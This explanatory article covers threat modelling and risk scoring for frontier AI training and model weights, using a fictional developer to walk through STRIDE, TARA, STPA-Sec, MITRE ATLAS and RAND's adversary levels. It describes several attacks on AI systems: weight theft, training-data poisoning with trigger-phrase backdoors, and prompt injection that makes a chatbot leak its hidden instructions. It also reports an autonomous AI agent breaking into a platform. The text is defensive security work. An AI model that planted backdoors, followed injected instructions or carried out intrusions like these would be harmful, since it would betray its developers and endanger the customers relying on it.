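# Threat modelling and risk scoring for frontier AI training and model weights

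## What is protected and how a threat analysis proceeds

Threat modelling is the practice of writing down in advance who might attack a system, by what route, and what its owner would lose. Risk scoring then ranks the routes so that a security team with limited staff and money knows where to start. Both practices come from software and defence engineering. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of their time, use them to defend an unusual asset, a set of files that is very expensive to produce but that anyone with a copy can use.

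### From raw data to a running model

Larkfield, a fictional developer, trains a large language model and sells access to it. It first collects training data by scraping text, code and images from public websites or buying them from companies that aggregate such data. A training run feeds this data through a neural network in small batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside the network, called weights, to slightly improve its predictions. The weights start out random and end up encoding nearly everything the model can do. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it.

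A training run can take months, and machines fail along the way, so Larkfield regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. A checkpoint often includes optimizer state, the extra numbers needed to resume training, which can make the file several times larger than the weights alone. Further training on smaller, more carefully chosen data teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and produces more checkpoints. The finished weights then go to the serving infrastructure, the machines and software that run the model and return its outputs. Customers reach the model through an application programming interface (API), a controlled channel for requests and replies, so they can use the model without receiving its weights.

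RAND (2024), the US research organisation, singled out the weights as the asset to protect, partly because they combine everything that went into training. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (about 750 words) from a finished model. These prices are dated, but the gap explains why weights attract thieves, who avoid the cost of training and pay only to run the model. RAND also thought the weights were easier to defend than the architecture (the layout of the network before training) or the training data. The weights run to terabytes, which makes copying easier to spot, whereas an engineer can memorise the architecture. Training data is hard to keep exclusive because so much of it was already public.

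### Theft and alteration

An adversary can harm Larkfield by stealing the weights, which breaches confidentiality, or by changing the model without authorisation, which breaches integrity. An outage breaches a third property, availability, but Larkfield would notice it quickly and could usually repair it.

Nobody can undo a theft of model weights, because the thief takes a copy and changing passwords does not disable that copy. Larkfield can watch for misuse and close accounts on its own servers, but not on the thief's. According to RAND, the thief would then need only computing power and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights might reveal. The model's built-in refusals offer little protection either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many safeguards reside in the weights themselves, so a thief could strip them and redistribute an unconstrained version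 at scale. It adds that theft by a rival state could erase years of technological lead. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats stolen weights as carrying the risks of an openly released model, potentially with none of the mitigations.

Alteration is different because Larkfield could reverse it by going back to a clean checkpoint, provided somebody knew that the model had been altered and which checkpoint was clean. Alteration is hard to notice because the model goes on working. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its billions of numbers, and testers see only its answers to the inputs they try. An adversary who slips poisoned examples into the training data may produce a model that behaves normally until a request contains some rare phrase. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, will show that someone changed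 a checkpoint after Larkfield took the fingerprint, but it will not reveal bad data that went in earlier.

After a break-in, investigators have to look for the two losses separately. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, and reached internal datasets and several credentials. The company's notice, which appears in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), also reports "no evidence of tampering". This is weaker assurance than it sounds, because a subtle change may leave nothing that an investigator knows to look for, whereas access tends to leave log entries. Hugging Face had also not yet finished its assessment.

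One weakness can sometimes allow both theft and tampering. Dark Reading's *Google AI Platform Bugs Leak Proprietary Enterprise LLMs* describes flaws, since fixed, in Vertex AI, a Google service on which companies train and run their own models. Researchers at the security firm Palo Alto Networks found that an attacker could have deployed a poisoned model there and used it to copy out the other fine-tuned models. RAND limited its study to theft, so a developer that works only from RAND's lists will have no entry for poisoned training data.

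### The vocabulary

Analysts describe all this with a small set of terms, which they do not always use consistently. The senses below are common ones.

| Term | Meaning | Example at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Someone or something able to cause a loss, usually with a reason to | A criminal group that wants to sell the weights |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that an adversary can use | A storage account that accepts a password with no further check |
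| Attack vector | One kind of step an adversary can take | Logging in with an engineer's stolen password |
| Attack path | A sequence of attack vectors from a starting position to a loss | Stolen password, then the checkpoint store, then a transfer to an outside server |
| Attack tree | A diagram with the loss at the top and the alternative or joint steps towards it branching below | "A checkpoint leaves the company", and under it "an employee copies it" or "an outsider logs in and gets the files out" |
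| Likelihood | The chance that an adversary tries a path and succeeds within a stated period | One in fifty over the next year |
| Impact | The size of the loss if the path succeeds | A rival runs the model without having paid to train it |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains, and that the owner accepts, after countermeasures | Larkfield caps outbound traffic and accepts that a very slow copy could still get out |

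A countermeasure is anything that prevents an attack, detects it or limits its harm. A risk score usually combines likelihood with impact. Analysts use it to rank attack paths, but it is not itself a probability of loss.

### The order of work in TARA

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, built Threat Assessment and Remediation Analysis (TARA) for defence acquisition, the long process by which the Pentagon specifies, buys and fields its systems. (ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for road vehicles, contains a different method with the same initials.) MITRE developed the threat half in fiscal year 2010. It learned from using that half alone that a ranking of attacks needs an engineering analysis of what to do about them, and added the countermeasure half the following year. Wynn, Whitmore and colleagues (2011), in *Threat Assessment & Remediation Analysis (TARA)*, set out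 the combined method for its sponsor in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The work runs as follows:

1. **Scope.** The team lists the assets, the range of attacks and the types of adversary that it will consider. Larkfield might take its checkpoint store and its serving machines, and consider both outsiders and employees.
2. **Candidate attacks.** The team compares the system's architecture with a catalogue of known attack vectors and pulls out every entry that might apply.
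3. **Elimination.** It strikes out the implausible ones, for instance an attack on a kind of database that the system does not contain.
4. **Scoring.** It rates the remaining attacks with a single scoring model, so that the results are comparable.
5. **Threat matrix.** It draws up a table with the attacks down the side, highest score first, and the assets across the top, subdivided by type of adversary. Where an asset is susceptible to an attack, the score goes into the cell. The column totals give a rough idea of which asset is most exposed.
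6. **Countermeasures.** It chooses which attacks to treat, lists measures that would work against them, weighs each measure's usefulness against its cost, and looks for the cheapest set that satisfies a stated selection rule.

*Threat Assessment and Remediation Analysis (TARA)* (Wynn, 2014) keeps this order but explicitly has the team model the system, and the places where an adversary could reach it, before searching the catalogue. By 2014, MITRE had carried out over a dozen TARA assessments for Air Force, Navy and Army programmes. These assessments are evidence that programme offices could use the method, but they don't show that the assessed systems withstood attack better as a result.

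The order suits an AI developer because it saves scoring, which is slow and subjective, for a short list. Wynn and colleagues concede that no two assessors will arrive at the same score for an attack. The order also lets a manager trace any countermeasure back to the attack it answers and the asset it protects. TARA fits a company whose files a foreign intelligence service might want, because Wynn and colleagues assume that a capable state-sponsored adversary can breach the security perimeter and may attack the system's security features as well.

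The method has drawbacks. If the team wrongly eliminates an attack, that attack never receives a score and may never get a second look. The catalogue can also go out of date, and Wynn and colleagues warn that an assessment based on stale data could do more harm than good. They also write that TARA cannot give a good result without system documentation, and Larkfield's documentation describes the storage and the network far better than it describes what the model will do.

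### The public record of weight theft

Scoring requires estimates of likelihood, but there is hardly any history of thefts to base them on. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although they noted reports of other breaches at AI companies. RAND, however, had written in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had "irreversibly leaked", referring to a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in 2024. The statements are compatible if theft means an intruder taking files from a developer's systems, since a leak can also start with someone who had legitimate access, though the distinction makes very little difference to the harm that follows.

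Events in 2026 have narrowed the December 2025 claim without overturning it. In the autumn, Alper's Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* still reported that few cases of weight theft were known. OpenAI and Anthropic had complained instead that Chinese companies were training their own models on the outputs of American ones, which imitates a model's behaviour without requiring its weights.

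Fireworks AI runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On 9 November it confirmed that an intruder had used internal credentials in an early October breach that affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A second intrusion, on 24 October, came through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. Investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group for the early October breach, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), a Chinese trade report on the company's bulletin, lists unfinished model weights among the data that the attackers accessed.

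Fireworks has confirmed that criminals accessed the weights of customers' unfinished models in its care, but published accounts leave it unclear whether they obtained a complete and usable set. No confirmed theft of a frontier developer's own weights appears to have become public by mid-November 2026. The Fireworks case also shows a breach of confidentiality leading to a breach of integrity. Cursor, a coding-tool company and Fireworks customer, stated that the attacker had used credentials from the exposed data to publish a malicious software extension, the Russian business outlet Инк reported.

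### Estimating likelihood from almost no cases

A count of thefts near zero does not show that the likelihood of theft is near zero. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers have each gone three years without a theft, and that each had the same independent chance *p* of a theft in each year. The probability of no thefts in those fifteen developer-years is (1 − *p*)¹⁵, which stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 18 per cent. This record therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, a yearly chance of nearly one in five for each developer. If only half of all thefts were detected, the limit would double to about 36 per cent. A real calculation would be less certain still, because models and adversaries change from year to year.

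Some thefts would probably stay hidden. A developer may never notice that its weights were copied, and one that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Alper reported that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' China committee, wrote to five American companies in the autumn of 2026 to ask for data on all known attempts to access their weights. His request suggests that the data are not public.

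Researchers have also broken into systems that no thief is known to have breached. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes a year-long project in which Wiz, a cloud-security company, tested Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, three platforms that host AI work for others. The researchers broke into all three and reached confidential customer material, including models and datasets. The platforms fixed the flaws, but a developer who looked only at publicly known thefts would have had no hint that the flaws existed.

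An empty record is a worse problem for a risk score, because it gives analysts no basis for ranking threats. Larkfield needs to know whether a bribed employee is a likelier route than a stolen password, but it can't compare the two from the absence of known thefts by either route. Analysts have to borrow evidence from elsewhere. RAND interviewed 32 experts and searched for precedents in attacks on digital systems of every kind. It listed an attack vector if it found a successful real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was emerging but likely, or if several of them testified to cases for which there was no public evidence. Larkfield can borrow evidence from the misuse of credentials at Fireworks in the same way.

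Evidence of that kind is mostly about what an adversary could do. How often anyone will try is still a judgement, so Larkfield does better to record it as a range than as a single figure. The range belongs in an assumption register (a list of what the analysis takes for granted), next to the name of the person responsible for it and the finding that would change it.

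## Modelling a system without a fixed functional specification

A team has to describe a system before it can list the ways to attack it. For most software this is tedious but possible. The developers diagram where the data goes and write a functional specification, which states what the system must do for each input. An analyst can then ask how an adversary might make it do something else. Nobody can write such a specification for a large language model. Larkfield's system is also hard to describe because its research code and the machines that run it change every week.

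Larkfield's model has one trillion parameters, or weights. At 2 bytes each, the finished weights take up 2 terabytes (TB). A training checkpoint takes up 14 TB because it also stores 12 more bytes per parameter for the optimizer state and a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight, called the master weight. Larkfield trains on its own large cluster of networked machines and keeps every checkpoint in one store. It serves customers from rented machines in two cloud regions, each with its own copy of the finished weights. The analysis covers theft, especially of the weights, and undetected changes to the model.

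### What the standard methods start from

The best-known method is Microsoft's STRIDE, named after six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining unauthorised rights). Analysts draw a diagram of the programs, data stores, outside parties and the data passing between them, then look for the six threats at each point. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022), which applied three methods to one ship system, credits STRIDE with a systematic search for threats to each component. However, an analyst cannot recognise tampering without knowing how the component behaves when nobody has tampered with it.

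TARA, the MITRE method described earlier, starts from technical documents. Wynn lists the logical and physical architecture, the management and external interfaces, user roles and permissions, bought-in products and, for a system already in use, records of past incidents. He considers a document useful if an adversary who meant to disrupt the system would want it. PASTA (the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis) and the ISO/SAE 21434 method for road vehicles, two other common methods, also begin with a description of the system. Users of the ISO/SAE method need that description before they can rate how feasible an attack is.

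| Method | What analysts need first | How far Larkfield can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | A data-flow diagram and the intended behaviour of each part | Good diagrams of storage and serving, an outdated one of the cluster, and no full account of the model's intended behaviour |
| PASTA | Business objectives and a breakdown of the application into its parts | Clear objectives, and a breakdown that stops at the model |
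| ISO/SAE 21434 method | An item definition: the boundary, functions and preliminary architecture of the thing under study | A stable boundary for serving, but none for the cluster |
| TARA | Technical documents | Interfaces, roles and cloud contracts, but little on research jobs |

The methods are still useful despite the entries in the right-hand column. Larkfield's checkpoint store and serving regions are ordinary, documented computer systems, so STRIDE works on them as usual. The methods fall short only for the model and the cluster, and each needs its own remedy.

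### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

Programmers write the rules of conventional software, but training infers a model's rules from data. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by the Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), gives this as the reason the results are hard to explain and validate. Larkfield has written policies on how its model should behave, but they state general aims and do not specify the correct reply to any particular request.

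Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling for AI describes two further complications. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so one odd reply proves very little. A model also receives instructions and data in a single stream, so a sentence inside a customer's document can act as a command, whereas conventional software would treat the document only as data.

The lack of a fixed functional specification matters most for undetected alteration. To show that someone has altered the model, Larkfield needs a record of how the unaltered model would have behaved, and the only such record is the model itself. Comparing the model with an earlier checkpoint is of limited help, because Larkfield trains the model further to change its behaviour.

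The cluster is a different case because it could be specified if it stopped changing. Researchers add data sources, install software packages, attach storage and start new tools without waiting for a security review. If a team needs three weeks to agree on a diagram, the diagram will be out of date when it is finished. Microsoft advises teams to model the system as it actually operates, not the simplified version in the design documents. For Larkfield, this means building the diagram from live records, such as a nightly export of network rules, accounts and permissions. Larkfield can keep the diagram accurate with automation and some discipline, but automation cannot produce a specification for the model.

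### Stretching STRIDE to fit a model

One response is to keep STRIDE's threat categories but redefine them, as *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) does. Tampering becomes poisoning data or models, information disclosure becomes recovering training data through repeated queries, and elevation of privilege becomes getting a model to ignore its safety training. Analysts map the data flows from collection to use, mark the boundaries where probabilistic behaviour matters, and check each boundary against the adapted list.

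Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried this in a test environment on one chatbot, which answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. It ran on Llama-3-8b, a small open model. They wrote or collected 50 hostile prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each prompt three times. Two reviewers judged whether the chatbot had strayed from its task, disclosed its hidden instructions or produced prohibited content. The attacks succeeded 80 per cent of the time. The researchers then stripped markup from incoming documents and wrapped each email in tags marking it as external, and the rate then fell to 15 per cent. The figures appear to be rounded, since some category rates are impossible with thirty attempts. For example, 85 per cent would be 25.5 attempts.

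The drop is large, but it measures the effect of two fixes against prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model reads. Nobody analysed the same chatbot without STRIDE-AI, so the result cannot show that the method led to better fixes than an experienced engineer would have chosen without it. The paper lists the single case study as a primary limitation.

The study shows almost nothing about training or weights. The testers sent text to a finished model and read its replies. They did not test a training set, a checkpoint or a serving machine, so a chatbot that resisted every hostile email could still be running on poisoned weights. The scoring would also mislead Larkfield. It multiplies a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5, and Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz give weight poisoning as an example of likelihood 1, because it takes significant resources and there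 are no public tools for it. Even with the highest impact, the score is then 5, which counts as low. That may be sensible for a shop's chatbot, but not when the attacker could be a foreign intelligence service, which has the resources and doesn't need public tools.

### Starting from assets

Larkfield does not have to know what its model will say in order to know which files it cannot afford to lose. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues build their method on this. They sort the contents of an AI system into eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, output details (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, the criteria for validating or monitoring the model, the results of that validation or monitoring, and hyperparameters, which are the chosen settings of the model, its data processing and its training. They put optimizer state under model parameters. They also recognise assets that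 matter only because they protect other assets, such as encryption keys. Larkfield's list looks like this:

| Asset | Type | Where it is | Why it is on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Dataset | Training cluster | Altered data can alter the model |
| Finished weights, 2 TB | Model parameters | Checkpoint store and both serving regions | A thief could run them, and an alteration would reach customers |
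| Training checkpoints, 14 TB each | Model parameters | Checkpoint store | A thief could also continue the training |
| Training settings | Hyperparameters | Training cluster | They reveal the architecture, and changing them changes the model |
| Tests and pass marks | Validation criteria | Training cluster | A weakened test could let an altered model through |
| Test results | Validation results | Training cluster | They show an adversary where the model is weak |
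| Customers' requests | Inputs | Serving regions | Anyone with an account can send text to the model |
| Replies | Outputs | Serving regions | They are a permitted way out of the network |
| Probabilities attached to replies | Output details | Serving regions | They help an outsider to imitate the model |
| Training code | None of the eight | Training cluster | Whoever changes it changes what training produces |
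| Passwords, keys and recorded hashes | None of the eight | Several systems | They protect everything above |

Analysts then work out what capabilities an adversary could gain over each asset. The usual categories of confidentiality and integrity are too coarse for this, so Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divide each into four capabilities. For confidentiality, an adversary might read the whole asset, read part of it, infer its properties indirectly, or observe only when and how often the system uses it. For integrity, an adversary might change anything in the asset, make limited changes, influence it through another asset, or add material to it without being able to read the rest. The ninth capability is withholding the asset.

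Contributing is the unusual one, because anyone who publishes a web page might be able to contribute to a scraped training set, and for some attacks that is enough. Someone who can only add a few records to a conventional database does limited damage. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off. The adversary has to contribute poisoned examples to the training data and later get the trigger into a request. If Larkfield's analysis shows that an adversary could do both, the attack is in scope. If the adversary could not do both, the attack fails, and the team records why.

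This lets the team reuse its work. When somebody publishes a new attack, Larkfield breaks it down into the capabilities it requires and compares them with those already on file, instead of re-examining the whole system. The analysis also identifies permissions that Larkfield can remove. Whatever the model does, a training job has to write to the weights but only has to read the source data, and a serving machine only has to read the weights.

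The method has some gaps. In their example of stealing encrypted personal data, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list the need to read the key and the data, but leave getting the data out as an exercise for the reader. With 2 TB of weights, that may be the hardest part of the theft. Their examples of validation criteria repeat their examples of inputs, so they don't help Larkfield work out how someone might tamper with its tests. The researchers applied the method to a document-search system and a coding assistant, neither of which resembles a training cluster, and did not measure whether teams that used it found more threats than teams that did not.

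An asset-centred analysis can do without a specification of the model's behaviour, but it still needs an accurate diagram of where the assets are. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that suggests threats and countermeasures from a list of assets, which it reads from an architecture diagram that users must draw first. Participants used the tool to recreate a threat model that experts had made for a healthcare platform, and they responded well to it. The researchers acknowledge that they could not prove the experts' model was complete.

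### Starting from losses and control

A list of assets says little about how people and machines act on one another, and some losses come about although every component works. STPA-Sec deals with these. It is the security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering in which analysts study who or what controls each process and what information the controller acts on. For undetected alteration, Larkfield would proceed as follows:

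1. **Losses.** The team names a loss, for example that customers receive an altered model, and the state of the system that could lead to it, for example that a serving region is running weights that nobody approved.
2. **Control structure.** It draws the chain of command. A release manager instructs a deployment program, the program copies a checkpoint to the serving regions, and the regions report back which checkpoint they are running.
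3. **Insecure control actions.** It goes through a set of prompts for each command. The manager might approve a bad checkpoint, fail to withdraw one, or approve one before the tests have finished. The program might stop copying too soon.
4. **Loss scenarios.** It looks for causes. The manager might approve a bad checkpoint because the test report on the screen belongs to a different one.

In the last scenario, the store, the tests and the deployment program all work properly, so an analyst who applied STRIDE to each of them separately could easily miss the problem.

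The approach suits AI because analysts do not have to assume that a hazard begins with a fault. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI might operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard. Applications to frontier AI are recent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives, among other things, the requirement that safeguards and oversight match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. This is a reasonable aim, but treating it as a requirement brings back the original problem, because Larkfield would have to know what those capabilities are.

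STPA-Sec also needs facts about the system. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) explains that an analyst must model the control structure and identify the software, protocols and operating system in each component. The connections are worth modelling because attackers can exploit them. The paper found that 11 of 15 medical devices that use machine learning were open to an attack in which someone feeds false readings to the model, often through connected equipment such as a glucose meter or a camera, without having to break into the device that runs the model.

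STPA-Sec is weak at identifying theft, which is a serious problem for Larkfield. Yu et al. (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, explain why, using the example of a vehicle's software update. The request for the update and the response to it are control actions, so the analyst studies what happens if either goes wrong. An eavesdropper changes neither and does not appear in the diagram. Similarly, Larkfield's deployment program could deliver the right checkpoint to the right region, on time, while an intruder kept a copy.

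Their remedy is to draw the flow of data and the functions that process it instead of the chain of commands. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020), an earlier version of the study, compares the two approaches on a system that unlocks a car from a smartphone. The data-flow version produced a counterpart to every scenario from the original method, as well as extra ones, such as an attacker tying up computing resources to delay a response. This is encouraging, but the same analysts applied both methods to one small system, and they concede that this might have influenced the outcome. They recommend the data-flow version where data is the core asset and the original where the main goal is a secure service. Larkfield has both, so it would use a data-flow diagram for theft and a control diagram for alteration.

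### Invariants and the untrusted model

A security invariant is a property of a system that must hold whatever the model or its users do. Microsoft similarly advises teams to set clear "never do" boundaries early and to design controls on the assumption that the model may misunderstand what someone intends.

The safest way to write invariants is to treat the model as an untrusted component, much as one would treat a program sent in by a stranger. The analyst supposes that the model will produce the worst possible output and works out what the rest of the system would do with it. Any rule that matters then has to be enforced by something other than the model. Telling the model never to reveal a password is not an invariant, because a clever request might get round it. Keeping the password where the model cannot reach it can be one. Larkfield adopts three:

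1. **Limited outflow.** Each serving region sends out at most 50 gigabytes (GB) a day. Network equipment that neither the model nor the serving software can reconfigure enforces the limit.
2. **Two approvals.** No checkpoint goes from the store to a machine outside the training cluster unless two named people approve the transfer.
3. **Matching hashes.** A serving machine loads weights only if their hash matches the one that Larkfield recorded when it approved the release.

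The first invariant is practical because text is compact. Fifty gigabytes a day is enough for roughly ten billion tokens of replies, while 2 TB of weights would take 40 days to leave through one region even if the thief had the whole allowance. The limit only delays theft, so Larkfield would still have to notice the traffic before the transfer finished. A thief who first compressed the weights to half a byte per parameter, with some loss of quality, could move the resulting 0.5 TB in ten days, or in five by using both regions.

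The second invariant stops one employee, or an outsider with one stolen account, from sending a checkpoint directly out of the store. It does not stop a researcher who legitimately loads the weights on the cluster from copying them there. The third detects only changes made to the file after approval.

Treating the model as untrusted protects Larkfield's systems from the model, but it does not protect customers from bad answers. A backdoored model could give a customer subtly faulty code without violating any of the three invariants. Invariants are a good defence against theft, because theft has to cross a boundary that Larkfield can watch, but they cover alteration only while the model exists as a finished file.

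### The assumption register

Every method so far relies on assumptions, usually without recording them. *SAFE and Secure*, which describes a hazard analysis that covers safety and security together, documents system assumptions that other analyses leave implicit. Larkfield does the same in its assumption register and also records why it believes each assumption.

The entries that need the most care concern things that Larkfield did not build and cannot inspect. If a team assumed the worst about all of them, it could never rent a machine or buy a dataset. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest justifying less pessimistic assumptions with provenance records, the producer's reputation, or the fact that many people have used and studied the product. Reputation is the weakest of these justifications. Google has a strong reputation, and researchers still found the Vertex AI flaws that would have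 let an attacker copy out other models.

| | Assumption | Reason for believing it | Owner | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The cloud provider's staff and its other customers cannot read the memory of Larkfield's serving machines | The contract and the provider's security audits | Head of serving | A newly found flaw in how the provider separates its customers |
| A2 | All traffic leaving the training cluster passes through one logged gateway | The nightly export of network rules | Network lead | Any connection that bypasses the gateway |
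| A3 | Nobody who can write to the checkpoint store can also change the recorded hashes | Separate systems with separate accounts | Security lead | One account that holds both permissions |
| A4 | Outsiders can add to the data that Larkfield scrapes, but cannot change its stored copy | Only the data team's accounts can write to the copy | Data lead | A change to a stored file that nobody on the team made |
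| A5 | AI coding agents on the cluster hold no credentials for the checkpoint store | Each agent has its own restricted account | Head of research tools | A log entry that shows an agent opening a checkpoint |

The invariants depend on these entries. If A3 is false, an intruder can alter both a checkpoint and its recorded hash, and the serving machines will load the altered file without detecting the change. A2 matters because the second invariant leaves the cluster open, so the gateway is where Larkfield would hope to detect weights leaving. A5 follows from treating the model as untrusted. Larkfield's researchers use AI agents to write and run code, so a component with unspecified behaviour shares a network with the training runs. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that an AI agent system can carry out an intrusion.

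Larkfield can use the register to see which conclusions to reopen when a fact changes, but not to find attacks. On a cluster that changes weekly, A2 and A5 need checking about once a week. The register's obvious weakness is that it omits assumptions nobody noticed making. Larkfield should have someone from outside the team review it before scoring begins, because an outsider who reads the diagrams and keeps asking "how do you know?" will usually find a few more.

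### Drawing attacks from catalogues and trees

Once the team has described the system, it can collect candidate attacks from two public catalogues that MITRE maintains. ATT&CK covers attacks on ordinary computer systems, and *ATLAS* (2020) covers attacks on AI. Both group attacks by tactic (what the adversary is trying to achieve at that stage) and then by technique (how). The 2026.07 release of ATLAS has 16 tactics, including reconnaissance, initial access, credential access, exfiltration (getting data out) and impact. It also grades techniques by maturity. Roughly, "Feasible" means the technique works in research, "Demonstrated" means someone has shown it in a realistic test, and "Realized" means a real adversary has used it.

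The search covers one feature at a time. For the checkpoint store, Larkfield would look under the tactic of collection, where ATLAS lists model repositories and object stores (a common kind of cloud storage) as frequent targets. For the cluster, it would look under lateral movement, the step from one compromised machine to the next, where ATLAS lists model registries, notebooks and training pipelines. Analysts using TARA keep a separate "shopping cart" of attack vectors for each feature, and Wynn reports that each cart holds dozens. Larkfield needs ATT&CK as well as ATLAS because a thief with a stolen password needs no knowledge of AI.

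Catalogues save work that other people have already done, but they can only contain what somebody has written down. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre that MITRE runs with industry, the ATT&CK team reads published reports and matches the behaviour in them to techniques. An attack is therefore included only if somebody noticed it, worked out what had happened and published an account. Weight theft has hardly any published cases, so catalogues have the least coverage where Larkfield most needs it. The "Feasible" grade in ATLAS helps because it admits techniques that no known adversary has used, but only those that somebody has already thought of.

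Catalogues are also slow to add threats. ATLAS dates from October 2020 but had no entry for lateral movement until October 2025, although ATT&CK had long had one. A team that relied on ATLAS alone in the summer of 2025 would have found no tactic for an intruder moving from a researcher's notebook to the training pipeline. Yu et al. see the same weakness in threat-oriented methods generally, which work well against known threats but are less efficient for relatively new systems and may overlook new kinds of attack.

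An attack tree makes up for some of this, because the team builds it down from the loss, not from past cases. Larkfield puts "a copy of the weights leaves the company" at the top. The three alternatives below it are that the copy comes from the checkpoint store, the training cluster or a serving region. Each alternative requires the adversary both to read the weights and to move them out. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues left the second requirement to the reader, but it is hard to overlook in a tree. The team keeps dividing until each item is a single step that it can assess.

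The Center for Threat-Informed Defense recommends brainstorming the tree first, then matching its steps to ATT&CK techniques and adding any techniques the team missed. Steps without a match stay in the tree. If Larkfield finds no entry for tampering with the tests that a new checkpoint must pass, that is a gap in the catalogue and not evidence that the attack would fail. People who have just read several hundred catalogued techniques tend to reproduce them, so Larkfield's team should draw its tree before it opens ATLAS.

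## Choosing the adversaries

An attack tree shows which steps lead to a loss, but not who could take them. A hobbyist with a laptop has no realistic chance of moving a checkpoint out of the company, but an intelligence service does this kind of work routinely. Larkfield therefore has to decide whom it is defending against before it rules out or scores any attack path. If it leaves out an adversary, it also leaves out every path that only that adversary could follow.

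### Five levels of operational capacity

RAND's 2024 study of weight theft grades adversaries by operational capacity (OC). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definitions to protecting research ideas.

| Level | Staff | Time | Budget | Access and support | Who fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | A hobbyist, or an experienced hacker who attacks targets at random |
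| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure, no access to the target | A professional hacker working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure and no access, or an insider's access | A well-known criminal group, an industrial spy, a disgruntled employee |
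| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

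RAND treats the levels as thresholds along a continuum, and each level includes everything the lower ones can do. Each level describes an operation rather than the people behind it, so a capable group that gives a target little attention is running an OC2 operation, even if it could manage OC3 with more effort.

The upper budgets look small because they cover only the operation. OC4's $10 million comes to $100,000 per person for the year, which would hardly pay their salaries. RAND explains that states build tools and access once and use them many times, so one more attack costs them far less than it would cost a newcomer. OC4 operations are therefore fairly common. The top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 a year, so a developer can be a target without being anyone's first priority. OC5 operations are much rarer. RAND cites a claim that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million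 a year on cyber operations, and a single OC5 operation at the upper limit would cost more than that.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that works with AI developers, adopts RAND's description of the top level and explains why an attacker would make such an effort. The draft mainly concerns a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. The laboratory's model would be worth more for the research it does in-house than as a product, and states would have strong incentives to acquire it or keep it from a rival. The draft also adds targets, including research software, inputs that an adversary could poison and outputs that it could use to imitate the model. Unlike RAND's adversary, who aims to steal the model, the draft's may also try to alter or disable it.

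### What a thief would do with the weights

An adversary's motive determines whether it would attempt the attacks it has the capacity for, and which file it would want. Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* goes through the possible motives. Banerjee describes the post as hastily written, but that matters little because its arguments are easy to check.

The simplest use of a stolen model is to run it. Banerjee doubts that a thief could profit from selling access, since a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to match the owner's prices. Private use is more attractive, especially if the model speeds up AI research and the developer has not yet released it. A released model loses its value to a thief sooner. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone may download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed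 models released four to seven months earlier. If other skills follow the same pattern, stealing Larkfield's current product would put a thief about half a year ahead of the free alternative.

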